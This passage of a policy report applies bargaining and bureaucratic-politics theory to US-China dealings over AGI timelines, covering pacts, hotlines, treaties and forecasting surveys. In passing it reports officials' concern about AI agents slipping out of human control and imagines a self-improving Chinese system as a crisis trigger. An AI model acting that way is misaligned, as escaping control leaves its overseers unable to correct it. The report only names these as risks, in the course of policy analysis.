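The texts are also useful inside China, where, Sheehan points out, officials who can connect a project to Xi's words have an advantage in regulatory disputes and grant applications. A safety researcher can now quote Xi on loss of control when asking for money, and an industrial ministry can quote the same speech in favor of open-source AI. If both do so, both will appear to a foreign reader to be following Xi, but the reader may still know nothing about what either expects.

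Outsiders cannot see the evidence that would settle most of this, such as what the armed forces and the security ministry tell Xi about AI, or what Politburo members say to each other. The fullest public account of the April 2025 session was a report by the state news agency Xinhua, according to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. Foreign governments may have spies or intercepted messages, but they would need to know who wrote an intercepted forecast and who read it before they could judge its importance. A paper by a junior military analyst who expects AGI in 2028 matters much more if Xi has adopted its view than if it was filed and ignored.

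### Racing to AGI or spreading AI

American advocates of racing often assume that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. An editor's introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts an American pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese leadership that so far seems to prefer applying AI to specific uses.

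The planning agency's record fits this description. At the November briefing, officials announced a first batch of 136 major projects for applying new technologies. Some Chinese scholars also doubt that current AI can do what its American promoters hope. The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that generative models are still limited to explicit, repetitive tasks and that productivity gains have barely spread beyond the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang and Qing published very different views of AI within about two months of each other, and Washington would be unwise to treat either view as China's position.

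Evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Such remarks give jacquesthibs the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Company statements can also be advertising. When Alibaba announced superintelligence as a goal in 2025, Sheehan said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025).

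Companies' beliefs matter even if the government doesn't share them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that scientists help shape Chinese policy and that Beijing does not fully control its companies. A Chinese company that expected AGI in 2029 could, like an American one, spend accordingly while the planning agency tracked the number of factory robots.

The evidence suggests that the Chinese government, as opposed to some Chinese companies, has put most of its public effort into spreading AI. This doesn't show that officials expect AGI late. A government that expects AGI soon might spread AI through its economy to pay for research or prepare its workers, and one that expects it late might still race if it thought the winner would gain an enormous advantage.

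### A Chinese moonshot in an American exercise

RAND has tested how Americans might respond if China were plainly racing to build AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold, which it said amounted to AGI, and wanted direct government support.

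Participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the 12-month schedule were true. They also debated what China could do to American security if it reached AGI first, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The key takeaways include no shared conclusion about Chinese intentions. The participants' main conclusion was that their own government needed a much better understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad.

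Participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they feared. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to obstruct China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had.

The scenario made the participants' task easier in one respect, because the reports said the party had made a decision. In a real case, the first sign might be a speech by one minister, a large order for chips, or a budget document that another ministry was still trying to block. The participants disagreed about how to respond even to a single Chinese plan with a date attached, and a divided Chinese government would have given them more to disagree about.

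### What a rival's choice reveals

Chinese leaders' actions may reveal what their texts don't. If Beijing rejects a pact with good terms, Washington might infer that Chinese officials have seen something encouraging in their laboratories, and revise its estimate of who is ahead.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use this kind of inference to argue against the popular explanation that wars happen when both sides have private reasons to think they will do well. They give the example of a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. Each then decides whether to play, without knowing what the other has decided. If both agree, whoever rolled the higher number wins a point, the other loses one, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

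A player who thought only about their own die would agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice knows that Bob would also need at least a 4 to agree, so her 4 can tie but can't win. Bob reasons the same way, and neither plays with a 4. A 5 can then only tie or lose, so they won't play with that either. Two sixes would tie and cost both players the fee, so they never play.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this for war. If both sides must choose to fight, either can choose a settlement instead, and everyone knows that war is wasteful, then private optimism cannot cause a war between rational states. Each side's willingness to fight should make the other less confident. The result still holds under some failures of reasoning, such as when leaders take information at face value, and Fey and Ramsay extend it to some cases in which the two sides start with different probabilities.

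Suppose Bob's side is divided between two offices. Either is equally likely to answer for him, and Alice can't tell which one did. One has looked at the die and reasons carefully. The other enjoys the contest and always agrees. With a fee of 0.1 points, Alice should now play with a 5 or a 6. If the careful office agrees only with a 6, there is a six-in-seven chance that a "yes" came from the office that always agrees, and a 5 usually beats that office. The careful office should still agree with a 6, since Alice may have a 5. So Alice and the careful office may both play with a 6, in which case they tie and each is charged the fee.

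This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an office that enjoys the contest doesn't regard it as wasteful. But it shows how a divided rival weakens the inference that would otherwise keep the peace. Alice learns less from Bob's answer, because it could have come from an office whose answer doesn't depend on the die.

China's refusal of a pact raises the same difficulty. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Chinese laboratories are close to AGI. A Chinese office that had seen the laboratories' unreleased results would refuse the pact 80 percent of the time if the laboratories were close and 20 percent of the time if they weren't. An office that hadn't seen the results would refuse 40 percent of the time in either case.

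| Who refused the pact | Washington's new estimate that Chinese laboratories are close |
|---|---|
| The office that has seen the results | 50% |
| The office that hasn't | 20% |
| One or the other, equally likely | 33% |

If Washington assumes that China is a single well-informed player, it will move its estimate straight to 50 percent. It might then accelerate because of a decision a trade official made over tariffs.

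Racing also differs from war in Fey and Ramsay's theorem, where both sides must consent to fight. A country can speed up its AI program without its rival's consent. Fey and Ramsay note that if one side can start a war alone, war can happen when only that side is optimistic. So one confident office in one government could start an AI race if it had the authority and the money.

### When open dissent makes a threat more credible

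American disagreements are much easier to see than Chinese ones, but they don't necessarily weaken the president's threats or promises. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) that a foreign government can learn about a threat from how the opposition party responds to it. Because the opposition wants to win office, it can gain by criticizing a threat the government doesn't mean, but it does better to support one that is genuine and likely to work.

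As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the president threatens to end talks on AI limits unless China admits inspectors. Before the threat, Beijing thought there was an even chance that the United States would carry it out. A serious president always makes the threat, and a bluffing one makes it half the time. The opposition, which has seen the classified evidence, supports 90 percent of serious threats and 30 percent of bluffs.

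| What Beijing sees | Chance that the threat is serious |
|---|---|
| The threat alone | 67% |
| The opposition supports it | 86% |
| The opposition objects | 22% |
| A party that objects to every threat objects to this one | 67% |

Dissent makes a threat less credible, but a country where people are free to dissent can make more credible threats when the opposition supports them. A president who knows that the opposition will expose a bluff also has less reason to try one. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain demanded that a French expedition leave the upper Nile, leading Liberals supported the Conservative government. French ministers could not hope that domestic opposition would make Britain back down, and they withdrew the expedition.

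The last row matters most for AI timelines. If an opposition leader objects because they have long expected AGI in 2050, the objection isn't evidence of a bluff. Beijing would have to know why someone dissents before it could learn anything from the dissent, but public debates about AI mix forecasts with party loyalty and industry lobbying.

China has no legal opposition party to confirm that a government threat is serious. When state media all repeat a threat, they add little to its credibility, because they would have repeated a bluff too. Disagreement in Chinese publications is therefore more informative than agreement, but hard to find on any subject where Xi has taken a clear position.

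In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Schultz modeled hawks and doves who might offer to cooperate with a long-standing rival, and found that hawks are better placed at home to do so. Voters can't be sure whether a dove makes an offer because the rival has become trustworthy or because doves always make offers, whereas a hawk who makes one probably has a good reason.

A foreign government can reason in the same way about its rival's offices. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China would honestly comply with an inspection scheme. If China's foreign ministry, which supports most international agreements, would endorse the scheme 95 percent of the time when China would comply and 80 percent of the time when it wouldn't, the ministry's endorsement raises the estimate only to 44 percent. If China's military would endorse it 50 percent of the time when China would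 comply and 5 percent of the time when it wouldn't, the military's endorsement raises the estimate to 87 percent. An endorsement from an even more hawkish office would raise the estimate further, but such an office might never endorse anything.

A hawk on China doesn't necessarily expect AGI soon, and a general who thinks AGI is decades away could accept strict limits on it without expecting to lose much. Washington would be wrong to treat that general's support as proof of trustworthiness. The most useful endorsement would come from an office that both distrusts the United States and believes AGI is close, because that office would think it was giving up the most.

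### Mistaking an office for a government

Governments also see divisions that aren't there. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a conciliatory letter, then a tougher one the next day that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hard-liners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. Later evidence indicates that he was behind both letters and had increased his demands. Kennedy publicly answered the first letter and had his brother deal with the missiles in Turkey privately, so the mistake did little harm.

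Chinese writers face the same problem when they interpret the US government's actions. In an essay in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou (2026) sees a deep contradiction within that government over who controls AI. Zhou cites reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, and the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Washington is divided, but these two examples are weak evidence of it. A single department that wanted AI for military use without a supplier's restrictions could have done both without contradicting itself.

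A rival can also make the opposite mistake and take one office's opinion for the whole government's. An American who read only the *Qiushi* essay might conclude that China fears extinction and is ready for a strict treaty, while one who read only the planning agency's briefing might conclude that China sees AI as a way to double industrial output. Even official accounts of the same conversation can leave different impressions. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while the Chinese government published a short account with little more detail, according to jacquesthibs.

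A rival can also exploit real divisions. Beijing could propose a pact that American safety officials would support but the Pentagon would oppose, then keep training models while they argued. It could also give reassuring evidence to legislators who already expect AGI late, hoping they would cut the budgets of agencies that expect it early. Washington could try the same in Beijing, although it would have fewer people to approach.

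These tactics are risky for a country that wants an agreement. If officials discover that a foreign government has been trying to set them against each other, the side that favored a deal will look naive, and its opponents will gain influence. A rival that wins over one office may also find that the office never had the power to deliver. It is safer to ask for a commitment that several offices would have to carry out, such as a budget for inspectors and access to a military laboratory. A government would find this difficult to provide if only its foreign ministry wanted the agreement.

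### When the people change before the pact ends

A rival that reads a government correctly today may be wrong about it in two years if its leader has changed. In *The Turnover Trap* (2007), the political scientist Scott Wolford argued that a rival learns over time how resolute a leader is, and that much of this knowledge becomes useless when the leader leaves. The successor then has a reason to take a hard line early to gain a reputation for resolve, and the rival has a reason to test whether the hard line is genuine. Wolford later argued that a rival that expects the next leader to be tougher may prefer to fight now, because it can't rely on today's terms lasting.

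For AI, the next leader's beliefs about timelines matter as well as their resolve. Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit for 2027 through 2031. Suppose also that China is sure the current administration will keep it, but sees a 40 percent chance that the president who takes office in January 2029 will withdraw at once. China can then expect an average of 3.8 years of American compliance out of five.

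That average hides a disagreement among Chinese officials. An official who expects AGI in 2028 can count on the limit still being in force when it matters most, while one who expects AGI in 2031 thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the limit will be gone by then. The two might trust the current president equally and still value the president's signature very differently.

Congress will change sooner, in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning them in the November 2026 elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Chinese analysts will then probably see more American disagreement about AI. Some of it will be new, but hearings also make officials say in public what they have been saying to each other in private. An analyst who counted critical statements in 2026 and 2027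 could conclude that Washington had become more divided, even if the only change was that more of the disagreement was public.

The new majority could also make an American offer more credible. If Democratic committee chairs supported a pact that a Republican president had negotiated, Beijing would have some evidence that the next administration would keep it, whichever party won. But a limit that ran through 2031 would still span three Congresses. Members who approved it because they expected AGI in 2030 might have left Congress by 2029, or might have decided by then that AGI was further off and the limit was too burdensome.

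Turnover is a problem in China too, although it is less regular. Xi has no term limit, but he has removed many senior officers since 2023, and the generals who advise him on AI in 2031 may not be the ones who advise him now. Some knowledge survives these changes because a new minister inherits staff, files and test results. The minister may reach the same forecast as the last one after reading the files and results, but might not read them if they came from staff the minister distrusts.

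Negotiators can reduce the danger by making each side do more while the people who signed are likely to be in office. For example, China could ask for inspectors to have access to American data centers before January 2029, so that if the United States later withdrew, China would at least know what had been built. This would suit Chinese officials who expect AGI in 2028 better than those who expect it in 2031, and the second group might hold out for something a new president couldn't easily take back.

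## When one belief per state is a good enough simplification

The assumption that a state acts as a single player has survived decades of criticism partly because a model that tracked every office's forecast, every veto and every coming election would be very hard to use. Its defenders also have other good arguments.

### What extra offices cost a model

In the repeated model of the pact, a country's choice depends on five numbers, including the annual arrival probability and the harm from racing, so a model of two countries needs ten. If each country has four offices with their own views on all five, the model needs 40, plus some measure of how much each office's opinion counts. Outsiders know hardly any of these. An analyst free to choose them all could explain why two countries signed a treaty and, with a few changes, why they didn't.

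Bendor and Hammond make a similar complaint about Allison's bureaucratic-politics model, which includes officials' personalities, working styles and personal debts as well as their jobs. They call it "an analytical kitchen sink" and warn that a theory with too many variables may not explain even one case well.

Bendor and Hammond also think Allison gave the single-player model an unfair test. He left out uncertainty, looked at only one moment and paid little attention to how a rival would respond, so the model was almost bound to do badly. They illustrate a better version with a game about inspections. The United States wants to watch Cuba closely if missiles are coming and save the effort if they aren't, while the Soviet Union wants to send missiles only if nobody is watching closely. Neither can settle on one policy without the other exploiting it, so each has to be unpredictable. An outsider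 who saw close inspections one month and lax ones the next might suspect a struggle between agencies, but a single rational player could behave the same way.

A single player can also be unsure when AGI will arrive. Suppose half of a government's officials expect it in 2029 and half in 2040. A modeler could replace them with one player who gives each year a 50 percent chance. This may work well for one decision by a leader who gives both halves equal weight. It becomes misleading when both halves have to consent, or when news arrives that only one half believes.

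Simple models also have a good record. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, credit bargaining theory with explaining civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism in the same terms as wars between states. They also credit it with the idea that democracies rarely fight each other because open politics gives a rival more information. But that explanation, which they take from Schultz, needs a government and an opposition inside the state. Here the theory advanced by adding one domestic player to a model that already worked, in the order Fearon recommended in his footnote.

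### Presidents and their advisers

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner objected that Allison underrated the president. The president appoints the heads of the departments, decides who gets a hearing and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too much, so the heads tend to share the president's values. Department heads also don't reliably speak for their departments. In 1966 and 1967, for example, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military. Krasner also thought it dangerous to blame policy on the bureaucracy, because voters can't punish it.

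Allison blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force for a ten-day delay before the flight that found the missiles in Cuba. Krasner rechecked the evidence and attributed only five of those days to the quarrel and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. He thinks agencies make policy on their own only where the president isn't paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, which also found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and close aides ignored an issue or had no clear policy on it.

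The political scientist Robert Art argued in 1973 that senior officials often share assumptions. In passages quoted by Bendor and Hammond, he observes that the leading officials were unanimous about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, and that only one or two questioned it over Cuba and Vietnam. Art also thinks that a split among advisers frees the president to choose. If so, a president whose intelligence chief expects AGI in 2028 and whose economists expect it in 2040 has more room to act on a personal view than one whose advisers all say 2028.

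These arguments are more convincing about aims than about dates. A president can appoint people who all want to stay ahead of China, but they may still expect AGI in different decades. Bendor and Hammond criticize Allison for blurring this distinction between goals and beliefs. They cite earlier work suggesting that officials who share a goal but hold different beliefs will try to persuade each other before they bargain. That might produce a single forecast, but only if someone has persuasive evidence.

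Bendor and Hammond think a president has to bargain with subordinates mainly when they have strong support elsewhere, for example in Congress, and the president has too little to offset it. Subordinates may also know more than the president about whether a problem exists, how to solve it or whether anyone is carrying out the solution. A president who recognizes this can consult more people and study the subject. The danger is greater when the president doesn't realize that information is missing. A president who hears a confident date for AGI from one agency may not know that another agency has test results pointing to a different date.

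Later evidence suggests that advisers have more influence than Krasner thought. Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer and two colleagues assembled records of 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,073 of the decision-makers were, according to the University of Michigan (2022), which hosted a talk on the work. They argue that advisers' own attitudes to force affect what the state does, even though the president is in charge. The study didn't cover forecasts, but if beliefs about AGI pass from advisers to presidents in a similar way, a modeler could be right to use the president's expected date for AGI and still have to revise it whenever the president changed advisers.

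### Decisions in a crisis

In a crisis, far fewer people's beliefs affect what a state decides. Kennedy handled the missile crisis with a small committee, the ExCom. After the loss of an American U-2, he overrode the committee's decision to bomb an air-defense base in Cuba. His brother Robert later wrote of the crisis at its peak that "no committee was going to make this decision". A model of that week could be fairly accurate with John Kennedy's beliefs alone.

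Krasner concedes that a president in a hurry may have to accept whatever the agencies have ready. The Air Force had classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, so it wouldn't guarantee that a limited strike would destroy them all. Kennedy had already chosen the blockade when civilian experts established that the missiles were not mobile. Krasner doubts that knowing this sooner would have changed the choice, but is more worried about how the Navy carried out the blockade. Kennedy ordered the blockade line moved closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, but Allison suggests that the ships didn't move. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to surface before the president knew it had found any.

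An AI crisis might begin with a report that a Chinese system was improving itself. The president would have to use whatever estimate the testers had on file, perhaps one they wrote months earlier for another purpose. The government would then act on one belief, as in the model, but the modeler would need to know which office supplied it.

Even in a crisis, leaders usually consult a group, and a modeler who treats that group as one person assumes that groups think much as individuals do. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments. Each concerned a bias that can make people more hawkish:

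- Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it.
- Intentionality bias is assuming that somebody caused harm on purpose.
- Risk seeking over losses is preferring a gamble to a certain loss, even when the gamble is no better on average.

Participants made decisions alone, in groups of equals or in groups with a leader. Neither kind of group was significantly less prone to these biases than individuals were. Diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told Harvard University (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea for bad decisions. Kertzer applied it to the invasion of Ukraine, suggesting that early setbacks might have made Vladimir Putin more willing to take risks and that consulting a group was unlikely to reduce this tendency.

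The experiments support treating a small group as one person when its members share a bias. If each of seven advisers would distrust a Chinese offer, the seven together will probably distrust it too. But the experiments were not about how people with conflicting forecasts settle on a joint one. If four of the seven expect AGI by 2029 and three expect it after 2045, no single adviser's forecast can represent the whole group.

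### Whether shared evidence brings forecasts together

Officials may also come to agree as evidence accumulates, which would make the single-belief assumption more accurate. How quickly this happens depends on the strength of the evidence. In the example with four offices, the intelligence agencies see an 83 percent chance of AGI within five years and the legislature sees 10 percent. Suppose both learn of a test result that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive within five years as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, their estimates rise to 91 and 18 percent, so the gap barely changes. A result 20 times as likely would instead raise them to 99 and nearly 70 percent. The two would still be about 30 points apart, but both would think AGI more likely than not within five years.

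This assumes they agree about what the result means. If legislators suspect that the company rigged the test, their estimate may not change.

The best data on convergence come from forecasters rather than officials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that gave ratings in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026 of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. The scale runs to 10, and level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Panelists also forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

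| Group | Average rating, 2025 | Average rating, 2026 | Longest task by end of 2026 | Year AI can do eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 7.50 | 7.89 | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 3 hours | 2037 |

The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The task forecasts suggest that shared evidence brings people closer to agreement about the near future than about later years. Three groups were within half an hour of each other on how long a task AI would manage by December, but differed by nine years on when it would manage eight-hour tasks. On May 8, with the survey still open, new test results put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three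 hours and six minutes, so the people who gave the later dates may already think they are too late.

The median expert on this panel saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues began surveying national security practitioners ten days after the panel's survey began, and the practitioners' median answer was 2032. Definitions probably explain part of the 18-year difference. The panel's version of AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor and outperform 90 percent of professionals at most of the non-physical work in every such occupation. Still, access to the same news about the same models didn't lead the two groups to similar dates.

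Some experts have since moved toward earlier dates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI might come as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. Economic officials have heard similar arguments. On October 17, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) describes it as an attempt to tell economists, bankers and policymakers to expect "significant, rapid change". Some of them may have left with their forecasts unchanged. Public examples of two offices revising their dates after the same event are hard to find because almost no office has published a date.

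### A working test

The test in this paragraph is original to this report. Treating a state as having one belief about AI timelines is good enough when the estimates of everyone who must consent to a decision fall on the same side of the point where the preferred choice changes. It isn't good enough when their estimates fall on both sides, when someone else may soon be making the decision, or when an office can withhold information or refuse to comply.

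The test works because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs. If every estimate is above the switching point, so is every average of them, and a modeler who gets the weights wrong will still predict the right choice. In the first version of the pact, the switching point was an annual arrival probability of about 9.1 percent. If only the intelligence agencies (30 percent) and the military (15 percent) must consent, any figure between theirs leads to the same rejection. If the economic ministry (5 percent) must also consent, the modeler needs to know how the government settles disagreements.

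The test covers only whether a government accepts an offer. It isn't enough for a modeler who wants to know how large a payment the government would require. For example, the intelligence agencies and the military both reject the pact, but the agencies would need a larger payment to accept it.

Some disagreements between offices hardly matter. An office whose estimate is 8 percent would expect to gain 0.9 points from the pact, and one whose estimate is 10 percent would expect to lose 0.6. They would disagree about the pact, but a small concession would be enough to bring them to agreement.

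The offices must also agree on which choice an early date favors. Office 1 and Office 2, which opposed a pact for opposite reasons, don't meet this condition, so no single belief could represent them both.

### A hotline, a treaty and a secret program

A leader-level hotline on AI incidents is the easiest of these three cases. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had met in September and discussed AI agents slipping out of control, and terrorists and other private groups using AI to attack computer networks or spread disease. An official who expects AGI next year and one who thinks it will never arrive could both want the two countries to have a way to warn each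 other about such things.

If the hotline costs $20 million a year and would prevent $20 billion of damage in a serious incident, it is worth having when the chance of such an incident is above 0.1 percent a year. Few officials would put the chance lower than that, whatever their timelines. The president might not need the Senate's approval either, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their 1963 hotline with a memorandum of understanding. The week before Stan's article, Trump said he didn't want an AI safety deal with China, but a leader who refuses limits on AI can still agree to a hotline for warnings about it.

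One belief is therefore enough to predict whether a government would set up the hotline, but not whether it would use the hotline well. An agency that discovered an incident might be slow to tell the president if the warning would expose a weakness in its own systems. A model of how the hotline works in practice would have to include that agency, though the agency's AI timeline still wouldn't matter much.

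A treaty capping training runs fails every part of the test. Suppose officials agree that a five-year cap is justified if the chance of AGI during those years is above 40 percent. The intelligence agencies (83 percent) and the military (56 percent) put the chance above that threshold, while the economic ministry (23 percent) and the legislature (10 percent) put it below. The president and two-thirds of the Senate have to consent, a new president will take office partway through, and agencies that dislike the treaty will have to let inspectors into their laboratories.

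The modeler still doesn't need all 40 numbers. The modeler could start with the beliefs of the current president, the next one, and the senator whose vote would decide whether the treaty passed, then add the agency best placed to obstruct inspections. Strong evidence could simplify the problem further. After the test result that was 20 times as likely if AGI was near, all four offices' estimates would be above 40 percent, and one belief would be enough to predict whether the government signed. The next president would still have to decide whether to keep the treaty.

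A secret decision to speed up comes closest to a choice by a single player. The president might need only a few advisers, an agency with money to spend and one or two companies. If they all expect AGI soon enough to make racing worthwhile, the model needs only one arrival date for AGI. It should use the date the president expects rather than a government-wide average, because most officials wouldn't know about the decision.

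But secrecy also excludes people who might have corrected the president's estimate. If only one agency knows how the program is going, it can push that estimate earlier or later, like the biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. Large purchases of chips and electricity are also hard to hide for long, and each office that finds out might obstruct the program or tell Congress.

A new leader can also inherit a secret program suddenly. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945. A president who inherited a secret AI program in the same way might have no view on when AGI would arrive, and would probably adopt the view of the officials running it.
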